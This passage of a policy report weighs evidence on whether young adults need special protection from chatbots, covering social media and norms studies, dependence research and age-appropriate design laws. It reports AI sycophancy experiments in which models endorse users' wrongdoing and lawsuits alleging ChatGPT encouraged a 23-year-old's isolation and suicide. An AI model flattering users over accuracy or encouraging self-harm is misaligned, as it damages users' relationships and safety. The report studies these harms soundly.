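| 20 | −0.06 | −0.14 to 0.03 | +0.02 | −0.06 to 0.11 |

The result at 19 is unlikely to be due to chance. Orben and colleagues estimated 22 of these effects, one for each sex at each age from 10 to 20, so about one would probably be significant by chance. But the result at 19 appeared separately in women and men, and both p-values were about 0.001 or less. The effect was small, though, at 0.16 points, and had almost disappeared a year later.

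Orben and colleagues speculate that many people move away from home at about 19 and lose touch with their friends. This could make them more sensitive to social media. Loneliness after a move could also produce the same result without any greater sensitivity, by leading a student to spend more time online and making her less satisfied a year later. The model can't rule this out because it removes only influences that stay constant. If moving matters rather than age, a chatbot could respond to a user who mentions a recent move, whether she is 19 or 45.

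The yearly data stop at 21, so the study can't show whether 19-year-olds are more sensitive than people in their thirties. A separate comparison covered 72,287 people aged 10 to 80 at single points in time. The link between heavy use and low satisfaction was strongest in adolescence, but among men it was stronger at ages 26 to 29 than at 22 to 25, the opposite of the pattern that would support a special rule for under-25s.

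*Conceptualizing age‐appropriate social media to support children's digital futures*, a 2025 commentary, argues that these windows would be hard to turn into policy because girls and boys would need different age limits. The result at 19 would not require separate limits for women and men, but a law that protected people for only that year would be very odd.

One experiment compared young adults with older ones. Allcott, Stroud, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, paid people to deactivate one of the two platforms for six weeks before the 2020 US election, while a control group deactivated for only one week. About 36,000 people over 18 took part, according to NDTV's *36,000 People Quit Social Media For Six Weeks*.

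Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Both changes are tiny. The larger one would move a person from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. The benefit of leaving Facebook came mainly from people over 35, while the benefit of leaving Instagram came mainly from women under 25.

The age results are exploratory, and NDTV reports that the overall Instagram effect was no longer statistically significant under stricter tests. Participants also spent much of the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment measures the effect of switching apps more than the effect of giving up social media. Still, it is the only randomised study here that covers both young and older adults, and it does not support the idea that social media in general affects young adults more, so a rule based on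 it would have to be about particular products.

### Telling students what other students drink

Students tend to overestimate how much other students drink, so universities have tried telling them the true figure in the hope that they will drink less. This is the closest parallel to a chatbot telling a 20-year-old what most people her age do.

Giving students social norms information has very little effect on their drinking. Cochrane's *Social norms interventions are not effective enough on their own*, a 2015 review, covered 70 trials with 44,958 students. At least four months later, students given this information had 0.9 fewer drinks a week, compared with a baseline of 13.7. If 43.9% of students binge drink, the information would reduce that to about 41%. The reviewers concluded that the benefits were too small to matter in practice, and warned that flaws in the trials might have exaggerated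 them.

Feedback may reduce students' drinking more when they receive it face to face than when they read it on a website. In some trials, students who received feedback on a website drank on 0.17 fewer days a week, from a baseline of 2.74, while those who received it face to face drank on 0.32 fewer days. Both estimates are imprecise, so the difference could be due to chance. Campaigns aimed at a whole campus had no detectable effect on how often students drank.

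All the participants were students, so the review can't show whether 45-year-olds would have changed their drinking by more or by less. It does count against the idea that young adults do whatever they are told their peers do. Correcting a false belief may also have less effect than creating one, since a student who learns that others drink less than she thought still has the same friends and the same parties to go to.

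### From a character to a chatbot persona

A chatbot persona probably has the greatest advantage over a television character in two of Bandura's four processes, retention and reproduction. A series can show someone asking for a pay rise, but a persona can rehearse the conversation with the user, correct her mistakes and remind her of it on the morning of the meeting. It can also help her prepare to act on a bad idea in the same way.

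A chatbot persona gives users less motivation to imitate it than a character in a series does. Viewers see what happens to a character who drops out of university, and how her friends and parents react. A persona that says it dropped out and has never been happier has no degree to lose and no friends whose reactions the user could observe, so its story is no evidence of what would happen to the user. The story may still influence her, since MTV Shuga influenced the Nigerian viewers even though they presumably knew it was fiction. But that series probably worked mainly by giving them accurate information, which a chatbot can provide without a persona.

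A persona also has no peer group, so it can claim that a behaviour is common but can't show it. In Chierchia and colleagues' experiment, people followed other people's donations more often than a computer's, which suggests that a machine's example may count for less. A chatbot can get around this by citing real people, as in "most students your age have a credit card". The user can ask where that claim comes from, which she can't do with a film, but this protects her only if she thinks to ask and the chatbot answers truthfully. A persona that treats debt as a joke is harder to question, because it conveys approval without making a claim she could check.

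Personas are also harder to study and correct. Researchers could look for an effect of "13 Reasons Why" because millions of people had access to the same episodes from the same day. When Netflix edited the suicide scene in July 2019, the change applied to all later viewers. A persona's replies vary between users and are private, so outsiders have no single scene to object to and often no release date to compare with death rates. The developer can study a persona much more easily, because it can randomly assign users of every age to different versions and compare what happens to them. Measuring how far chatbots influence users as advisers and companions requires experiments with chatbots themselves.

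## Chatbots as advisers and companions to young adults

Experiments on political persuasion measure the effect of one conversation. A chatbot may influence a student only slightly each time she asks about her flatmate, her moods or her mother, but if she asks several times a week, the effects could add up. She may also come to prefer the chatbot's company to other people's, which could change her life more than any argument about a policy.

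### How many young adults confide in chatbots

The best figures on the use of chatbots for mental-health advice come from two American surveys of people aged 12 to 21. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026, JAMA Pediatrics) surveyed 1,009 of them in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had at some point asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) asked a similar question in February and March 2025. The table's figures for ages 12 to 17 are calculated from the published totals and each age group's share of the population.

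| Age | Early 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 12–17 | about 8% | about 16% |
| 18–21 | 22.2% | 24.1% |
| All | 13.1% | 19.2% |

Use seems to have doubled among minors and barely changed among young adults. However, the first survey included only 147 people aged 18 to 21 and the second 322, so the true change at those ages could range from a fall of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 10. Neither survey included anyone over 21, so we can't tell from them whether young adults are more likely than older adults to ask a chatbot for this kind of help.

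In the later survey, 63% of those who had asked a chatbot for advice had told nobody about it, so no friend or parent could object if the advice was bad. About 92% called the advice at least somewhat helpful, but McBain and colleagues warn that this may reflect the chatbots' flattery rather than the quality of the advice.

Companion chatbots, such as Replika, offer users friendship, romance or another personal relationship. In a 2025 survey by the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, 31% of men and 23% of women aged 18 to 30 said they had chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner, compared with 19% of all adults. These figures include people who tried it once as a joke.

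Social use, broadly defined, is common among older people too. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports on 2,149 adults with an average age of 40 in four English-speaking countries. At any given time, 26% to 30% of them had used a chatbot in the previous four months for company, regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

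### What flattery does to a quarrel

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on thousands of personal questions and counted how often they endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. People answering the general advice questions endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models did so 48% more often, which appears to mean 48 percentage points. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had decided the writer was in the wrong. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may flatter users more or less.

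Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans on how flattery affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute from Reddit and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

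Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after flattery than after criticism.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
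| Imagined dispute, human or AI adviser | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Some participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be part of the explanation. Suppose a student tells a chatbot that she has stopped speaking to her flatmate because he hasn't paid his share of the bills. A reply that praises her for setting boundaries gives her no reason to wonder whether he has lost his job. If she never asks him and the friendship ends, she has one fewer person to talk to the next time something goes wrong, but she still has the chatbot, which she remembers as helpful.

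Participants trusted the flattering chatbot more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Since developers train models partly on users' ratings, this preference can lead to more flattery. But each participant read only one reply or had one conversation, so the experiments don't show that the effects build up over months.

The experiments also had no neutral condition, so part of each difference may come from criticism making people contrite rather than from flattery making them stubborn. In the live chats, nobody had established that the participants were in the wrong, so some of those who saw no need to apologise may have been right.

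The average participant was 38. Cheng and colleagues tested whether demographic and other personal traits changed the effect, reported no difference by age, and concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. Their result is only weak evidence that age doesn't matter. If a tenth of the people in the live chats were under 26, a direct comparison would reliably detect a difference only if flattery affected them about twice as much as everyone else. A test for a steady trend across all ages would be more sensitive, but it could miss a change confined to the early twenties.

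People's view of the adviser made a clearer difference. Flattery had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective and, in one experiment, on those with a positive attitude to AI. Similarly, chatbots in the Canadian election experiment had more effect on people who trusted AI.

### Conforming to machines

In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, some participants believed that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The first group trusted the writer more, but flattery changed both groups' judgement to a similar degree. Knowing that an adviser is a machine may therefore offer little protection against flattery.

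That seems to conflict with an experiment by Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*. They adapted a test by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people compare line lengths after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. According to Gizmodo, 60 adults took the test alone, with three other people or with three small humanoid robots. In two-thirds of the trials with companions, all three companions gave the same wrong answer. The adults often went along with the people but not with the robots. In a repeat of the experiment, children aged 7 to 9 did conform to the robots.

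Both results make sense if machines can influence adults by giving them information, but not by making them want to fit in. In Asch's test, the right answer is obvious, so an adult's main reason to give a wrong one is to fit in, and few adults care what a robot thinks of them. When someone quarrels with a flatmate, the right answer is less clear, so they have more reason to rely on an adviser that seems knowledgeable.

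Vollmer and colleagues' experiments are weak evidence about young adults. Only about 20 adults were tested with the robots, which is far too few to compare 20-year-olds with 50-year-olds. Nobody between 10 and 17 took part, so the age at which people stop conforming to robots could be anywhere in that range or later. The robots also only announced their answers, whereas a modern chatbot can give reasons and reply to objections.

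Several AI agents may exert more pressure than one. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), Tianqi Song and colleagues had people discuss social issues with either one agent or several, keeping the content of the conversation the same. People who talked with several agents felt more pressure and changed their opinions more. An app that puts a lonely student in a group chat with five agreeable characters could therefore influence her more than a single companion would. To test whether students are especially prone to this, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with enough people in their twenties and forties to compare the two age groups.

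### Loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports an experiment by researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, time with other people and emotional dependence before and after the four weeks. Emotional dependence means feeling distress without the chatbot and believing that one needs it.

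The first version of the paper reported small advantages for voice over text, which faded with heavy use. In a revised summary, Fang and colleagues report that the assigned conditions had no significant effects. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to spend beyond the required five minutes, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to it more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

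Older participants were more likely to be emotionally dependent on the chatbot at the end of the study, the opposite of the result that would support a special rule for young adults. This analysis was exploratory, and the published coefficient of 0.02 is hard to interpret. If it means 0.02 points per year of age, a 45-year-old would score half a point higher than a 20-year-old on the five-point scale, which is a large difference. If it is in standard deviations, the difference is negligible.

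People who choose a companion chatbot may react differently from people recruited to talk to ChatGPT in a study. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. Half of these users were 27 or younger. About a year later, 439 of the original 1,182 answered again. Those who had used the chatbots most intensively at first tended to use them more for company later, even if company hadn't been their original reason. Those who were most engaged at the follow-up reported lower well-being and spent less time with others in person.

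Zhang and colleagues argue that chatbots lower well-being by displacing human company. In their model, each additional standard deviation of chatbot use is associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people, and each standard deviation of time with other people is associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives a fall in well-being of only about 0.02 standard deviations. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because they measured time with other people only at the follow-up. Someone whose friends had moved away could have turned to the chatbot afterwards.

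Here too, older users were slightly more engaged after a year than younger users who had started with similar habits. Users roughly ten years older used chatbots about 0.1 standard deviations more intensively and more for companionship. Zhang and colleagues controlled for age, so their results don't show whether the link between heavy use and lower well-being is stronger in young people.

A randomised trial is a better way to find out what effects companion chatbots have. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people aged 18 to 72 to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on their relationships or social health. But people who most wanted company were more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike, and those who did reported larger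 effects on their relationships, for better or worse. Ten minutes a day is light use, so the trial doesn't rule out harm from heavier use.

### What young users gain

Chatbots can also help young adults. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) cites evidence that companion chatbots can reduce loneliness, ease distress and encourage self-reflection.

In an early trial in 2017, Kathleen Kara Fitzpatrick and colleagues assigned 70 people aged 18 to 28 to use either Woebot, a chatbot that taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, or an e-book about depression. After two weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen in the Woebot group but not in the e-book group. The trial was small and short, and Woebot followed a script, so the result may not apply to a general assistant whose replies are unscripted.

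A 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and about 30 of them (3%) said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have recovered anyway. Students whom Replika harmed may also have stopped using it before the survey. Still, a chatbot that refused to discuss despair with anyone under 26 might have left some of those 30 with nobody to talk to.

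Another person, when one is available, may help more than a chatbot. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues compared a highly supportive chatbot with a human peer in a preregistered study (abstract in beSpacific, *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). Fortune (2026) reports that first-year students in the study who texted a random peer became less lonely, while those who texted the chatbot every day did not. A university that wants to help lonely first-years should probably introduce them to each other before buying them a chatbot. However, a random peer is unlikely to answer at 3 a.m., and some students will tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a classmate.

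### Leaving home and losing support

If chatbots do cause more harm to young adults, the reason may be a recent upheaval, such as leaving home, rather than their age. Orben and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for their result on social media at age 19.

Folk and Dunn (2026) partly test this in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, which reports the survey Hedrih describes. They questioned 2,149 adults up to four times over a year and asked about moving, breaking up, starting a steady relationship and becoming a parent. Going through a major life event did not predict more social use of chatbots afterwards. People felt less connected after a breakup, but they didn't use chatbots more.

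Feeling emotionally isolated did predict more chatbot use four months later, and more chatbot use predicted more isolation. The second link disappeared when Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, and they describe all these analyses as exploratory. The results suggest that isolation matters more than the events that sometimes cause it. Someone who moves to live with a partner, for example, may have more company than before.

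The survey is not a fair test of leaving home, though, because the average participant was 40. People who move at that age often take their family with them, while 18-year-olds usually leave theirs behind. Folk and Dunn also tested whether life events lead people to use chatbots more, not whether chatbots do more harm to people soon after such events.

Some evidence suggests that lack of support matters at any age. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, Zhang and Zhao describe a vicious circle in which people with few social contacts are drawn to intense use of AI companions, see others even less and become lonelier. Guingrich and Graziano's finding about people who want company suggests the same.

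To separate the effects of age and circumstances, researchers could recruit people aged about 20 and about 45, making sure that half of each age group had recently moved away from their friends. They could then randomly assign some people in each group to use a companion chatbot. If circumstances matter, the chatbot should affect recent movers of both ages more than people who had not moved. If age matters, it should affect the 20-year-olds more than the 45-year-olds, whether or not they had moved.

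### Lawsuits over harm to users

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who had recently finished a master's degree at Texas A&M University, died by suicide in July 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in California that November. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to pull away from his family and, in a several-hour conversation on the night he died, encouraged his plan to kill himself. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the court filings. It also said that it trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of distress, calm conversations down and guide people towards real-world support.

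More recent suits focus on children. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed complaints alleging that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. Safeguards for teenagers would not have covered a 23-year-old. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

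A genuine, complete transcript shows exactly what a chatbot wrote to a person in danger, and one is enough to prove that a safeguard failed. If the person died, the transcript can't show whether a different reply would have saved them, although a court may have to decide that.

Individual cases are much less informative about age. Shamblin's parents filed one of seven suits that the same group of lawyers brought against OpenAI on the same day. The people at the centre of those suits were 17, 23, 26, 30, 32, 48 and 48 years old, which gives little reason to think the danger ends at 25. But seven cases can't show that risk is equal at all ages, because lawyers choose which cases to bring and some families are more likely to sue. Age may also affect which cases are discovered, since the parents of a 23-year-old may find the conversations on his phone, while nobody may ever look at the phone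 of a 60-year-old who lived alone.

Even a complete list of deaths would need to be compared with how much each age group confides in chatbots, because a group could have more deaths simply because it confides in them more. OpenAI could make this comparison better than any court, since it has records of conversations with users of every age and could check how often its safeguards fail in each age group.

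## How age-appropriate design codes work and where they stop

Lawsuits like these begin after someone is harmed. Governments have also tried to prevent harm through age-appropriate design codes, which are legal or regulatory standards for online services that children are likely to use. The best-known code, from the United Kingdom, protects only people under 18. But the reasoning behind it often applies to adults too, so it is a good place to look for standards that might suit young adults.

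### Who the UK code covers

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, issued the Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, in 2020. Companies have had to conform to it since September 2021. The full text, *Age appropriate design* (2022), explains how companies should apply existing data protection law to children, rather than creating new law. Courts must take it into account where relevant. If a company breaks the underlying law, the ICO can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

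The code covers most commercial online services that people under 18 are likely to use, including search engines, games and social media, even if the company designed them for adults. The ICO takes "likely" to mean more probable than not. Parliament excluded preventive and counselling services, such as dedicated online counselling apps. A chatbot that offers only counselling might therefore fall outside the code while a general wellbeing chatbot falls inside it, although people probably tell the counselling chatbot more sensitive things. Ordinary data protection law still applies to both.

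In later guidance, *'Likely to be accessed' by children*, the ICO explains that the code applies if more than an insignificant number of children use a service. Companies can't avoid this by banning under-18s in their terms of service or by asking users to state their age. The guidance compares two imaginary dating sites for adults. One has 2 million monthly users and is most popular with young adults. Market research shows that over 50,000 users, about 2.5%, are aged 15 to 17, so the company has to follow the code or keep children out. The other is for people over 50, and fewer than 20 of its 200,000 users are children, so the code doesn't apply.

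In its examples, the ICO treats a dating site's popularity with people aged 18 to 25 as evidence that the site appeals to children. If the same is true of chatbots, a company that builds one for young adults is more likely than most to have to follow the Children's Code. Even a study assistant for undergraduates would have some 17-year-old users, particularly in Scotland, where many students start university at that age.

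### How a chatbot company would apply it

The code contains 15 standards. The first, which shapes the rest, requires companies to make the best interests of the child a primary consideration in their designs. This principle comes from the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child. A company may still pursue profit, but the ICO thinks it unlikely that commercial interests will outweigh a child's right to privacy.

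Suppose a company is about to launch a general assistant that remembers past conversations and shows advertisements. It would apply the code roughly as follows:

1. **Check who will use it.** The company looks at research, its own data and the users of similar chatbots to judge whether children are likely to use this one.
2. **Assess the risks.** Before launch, it writes a data protection impact assessment, which describes what data it will collect, why it needs them and how this could harm children of different ages. Possible harms include compulsive use, lost sleep and unfair commercial pressure. If a high risk remains, the company must consult the ICO before going ahead.
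3. **Decide how to handle age.** The company asks whether it knows its users' ages well enough, given the risks. If it doesn't, it can reduce the risks, check ages more carefully or apply the code to everyone.
4. **Set the defaults.** It switches off advertising profiles, location tracking and other optional uses of data. When a user tries to turn one on, it briefly explains what will happen.

Memory would be the hardest setting to classify. A general assistant can answer questions without remembering earlier ones, so its memory is probably an optional extra and should start switched off. The makers of a companion chatbot could argue that nobody can have a relationship with something that forgets them, which would make memory part of the core service. The ICO warns that it will look very carefully at such claims.

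The ICO has examined Snap's risk assessment for My AI, the chatbot in its messaging app Snapchat. Snap launched My AI for paying subscribers in February 2023 and for all UK users that April, when about 13% of its monthly UK users were aged 13 to 17. In October the ICO provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks before launch, including the risk of targeting teenagers with marketing. It proposed to stop Snap from using UK users' data for My AI until Snap had properly assessed those risks.

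Snap then wrote a fifth version of its assessment, which the ICO accepted in its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024). The first four versions had apparently concluded that My AI posed a high risk to teenagers, but Snap said it had recorded this by mistake, and the ICO believed Snap. The case confirms that companies have to assess a chatbot's risks before they launch it. The ICO judged only the assessment and whether Snap should have consulted the regulator, so the case doesn't show that My AI became safer.

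For My AI, Snap recorded only whether each user was under 18, so a 19-year-old was in the same age group as a 60-year-old. It used the lower of each user's stated age and its own estimate. When its software detected that a user might want to buy something, Snap sent the query and the user's age group to Microsoft, which generated an advertisement for the chatbot's reply.

The UK has since put part of the code's approach into law. According to *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, an official guide for businesses updated in August 2026, companies have had a legal duty since 5 February to consider "children's higher protection matters" when they design services that children are likely to use. These include children's different needs at different ages and stages of development. A&O Shearman's *ICO updates guidance on using children's information* reports that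 the ICO thinks companies that follow the code will probably meet this duty. The ICO has not yet revised the code, but it is preparing a statutory code on AI that will cover children's data.

The ICO reported in August 2026 that improvements by online platforms had affected close to 5 million children since April 2024, according to MLex's *Platforms' privacy upgrades have reached millions of children, UK watchdog says* (2026). The figure does not measure how much those children benefited.

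### Which reasons end at 18

The ICO gives a reason for each standard. Some reasons depend on the user being legally a child, while others apply to anyone who uses a phone. The last column of the table is a judgement about whether each reason also holds for adults.

| Standard | What companies must do for children | Does the reason hold for adults? |
|---|---|---|
| Best interests | Make them a primary consideration | Only partly, since adults may judge their own interests |
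| Impact assessment | Assess risks before launch | Yes |
| Age-appropriate application | Establish age well enough for the risk, or protect everyone | Only if adults of different ages need different rules |
| Transparency | Explain data use briefly and clearly | Yes |
| Detrimental use of data | Avoid uses known to harm wellbeing | Yes, but adults may accept some risks |
| Policies | Keep published promises | Yes |
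| Default settings | Start with high privacy | Yes |
| Data minimisation | Collect only what the service needs | Yes |
| Data sharing | Share only for a compelling reason | Partly, since adults can agree to more |
| Geolocation | Start with tracking off, and show when it is on | Yes, since stalkers also target adults |
| Parental controls | Tell the child about any monitoring | No, except that adults should also know who is watching them |
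| Profiling | Start with it off, and prevent harmful recommendations | Mostly |
| Nudge techniques | Don't push users towards weaker privacy | Yes |
| Connected toys | Build in tools for following the code | Yes for shared devices, less so for toys |
| Online tools | Make it easy to use data rights and report problems | Yes |

The ICO wants high-privacy defaults because many children never change their settings. Many adults don't either, and the ICO also cites a general rule of data protection law that requires companies to limit data use by default, whatever the user's age. If a chatbot turns off advertising profiles by default, an adult who wants one can turn it on in a few seconds.

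Nudge techniques are design features that steer users towards the choice the designer prefers, such as a large green "yes" button above a tiny "no". A companion chatbot could do the same by saying it would love to remember everything so it can be a better friend. The ICO objects to companies exploiting people's need for affirmation in this way, and there is no reason to think this need disappears at 18 or 25. However, the standard applies only to nudges that get children to give up data or privacy, so it would not stop a chatbot from nudging a user to buy a course.

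The standard on detrimental use of data goes further. Companies should not use children's data to keep them online, for example by offering personalised rewards for continuing, and should not suggest that children will lose out if they stop. The ICO based this on precautionary advice from the UK's chief medical officers, who wanted more research. Precaution is easier to defend for children, because adults are entitled to take some risks with their own time. But a chatbot that makes users feel guilty for leaving is as disrespectful to a 50-year-old as to a child. In Fang and colleagues' trial, older participants ended up more dependent on ChatGPT than younger ones.

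Immaturity is the reason most likely to support a separate standard for young adults. The ICO describes 16- and 17-year-olds as still developing cognitively and emotionally, and sometimes impulsive, inclined to take risks and susceptible to rewards. Much of this would also fit a 19-year-old. Self-regulation is still improving at that age, according to Steinberg's 11-country study.

The protections for that age group are mild, though. The code divides children into five bands: 0 to 5, 6 to 9, 10 to 12, 13 to 15, and 16 to 17. For the youngest, the ICO recommends simple rules without explanations, and possibly settings that a child can't change without a parent. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the protections are mainly high privacy by default, clear explanations, choices that encourage conscious decisions, suggestions to take breaks, and information about where to get help. If the government extended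 this band to 25, almost all the protections a 20-year-old would get would also be acceptable to a 45-year-old. The main exception is a prompt to check with an adult before changing a setting, which wouldn't make sense for a 20-year-old.

Companies that are unsure of their users' ages can apply the code to everyone. The ICO says this doesn't require them to "infantilise" adults. A chatbot could still give simpler explanations to someone who says she is 16 and let her switch to the adult version.

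The code also has limits unrelated to age. It governs personal data, and the ICO does not regulate content. In *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms*, the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation argues that stronger enforcement would protect children from harm by AI, including chatbots. That is plausible for memory, advertising and features that keep users talking, but less so for sycophancy. A chatbot that assures a student she was right to stop speaking to her flatmate may be giving harmful advice even if it collects and shares only the data it needs to answer her.

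### European and American codes

The European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, under a part of the EU's Digital Services Act that applies to online platforms. The law firm CMS says the guidelines' main measures include private accounts by default and recommendation systems that don't push inappropriate content. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission will use them as a benchmark for judging whether a platform complies with the Act, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Issues Guidelines on the Protection of Minors* (2025).

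As in the UK, a platform can't avoid the EU's rules on protecting minors just by banning them in its terms. But 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that small companies are exempt unless their platform is very large. The Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public. A chatbot that only holds private conversations doesn't obviously fit that definition, so the UK code is a better model for chatbots.

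California passed its own Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022, and it has been in court almost ever since. NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, argues that it violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In March 2025 a federal court blocked the whole law while the case continued. A year later, the Ninth Circuit appeals court narrowed that order. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) summarises the result:

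| Part of the law | Ruling of 12 March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Definition of which services the law covers | NetChoice had not justified blocking it |
| Duty to estimate users' ages | NetChoice had not justified blocking it |
| Restrictions on using children's data | Still blocked, as probably too vague |
| Ban on "dark patterns", or manipulative designs | Still blocked, as probably too vague |

Both sides claimed to have won. NetChoice says five of the six provisions it challenged are still blocked. *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the law, says the court largely reversed the lower court's order. Both descriptions are defensible because that order had also blocked parts of the law that NetChoice had not challenged individually.

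The ruling sent the case back to the lower court. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the ruling revived the duty to give children the most protective privacy settings by default, but warn that the law could stay unenforceable for some time. California had earlier agreed to pause enforcement temporarily, and NetChoice could renew its challenge.

A law is too vague if companies can't tell what it forbids. California forbids using data in ways that are "materially detrimental" to a child's wellbeing, much like the UK standard on detrimental use. British companies can work with such a phrase because the ICO supplies guidance and examples, but in an American statute it risks being too vague. A requirement to act in young adults' best interests would probably meet the same objection. A requirement to keep advertising profiles off by default would be much clearer.

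Maryland passed a design code in 2024, and Nebraska and Vermont followed in 2025. Like California's, these laws protect people under 18. Holland & Knight notes that the terms the court found vague also appear in other states' codes, so those laws may face similar challenges.

### Laws written for chatbots

Lawmakers have begun to regulate companion chatbots directly, and some of the new duties protect adults as well as children. California's governor signed Senate Bill 243 in October 2025 (California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025)). The law covers AI systems that give human-like responses, meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations (ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI 'Companion Chatbot' Regulation* (2025)). New York's law on AI companions took effect a few weeks after the signing.

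| Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Say that the chatbot is AI | To adults who might be misled, and to all known minors | To everyone |
| Have a procedure for suicidal users and refer them to crisis services | For everyone | For everyone |
| Give reminders every three hours of continued use | To known minors, about taking a break and about the chatbot not being human | To everyone, about the chatbot not being human |
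| Limit sexual content | For known minors | No such duty |

The states disagree about whether adults need regular reminders, and neither distinguishes young adults from older ones. Both laws give users of every age the same protection against suicide, the most serious risk. A 23-year-old like Zane Shamblin would be entitled to a referral to a crisis service in either state, without the company having to guess his age.

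California companies must also report each year how many users they referred to crisis services, without including personal information, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. If the reports gave the number of referrals and total users for each age group, they would help show whether young adults are at greater risk. Users harmed when a company breaks the law can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

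Most newer proposals concern children. In October 2025, US senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from using AI companions. In March 2026, the UK government opened a consultation on protecting children who use social media, games and AI chatbots, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Joint ICO/Ofcom Statement on Age Assurance*.

China's rules are broader. They apply to AI that imitates a human personality and offers continuing emotional interaction, and came into force on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the government's December 2025 draft might cover either companions alone or virtually all chatbots. The final version excludes services without continuing emotional interaction, such as automated customer service,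 according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

Latham & Watkins also report that companies must act against addiction and give extra protection to minors and elderly users. For minors, the chatbot must not produce content that could encourage unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotions or promote harmful habits (Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026)). A 20-year-old gets the same protection as a 45-year-old and less than an 80-year-old. Visser and Krosnick's surveys offer some support for giving the elderly extra protection, though they also found 20-year-olds easier to sway than middle-aged people.

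### The EU ban on exploiting age

One existing law might already protect young adults because of their age. Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities. Four conditions must all hold:

1. Someone sells, deploys or uses the AI system.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
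3. Its purpose or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

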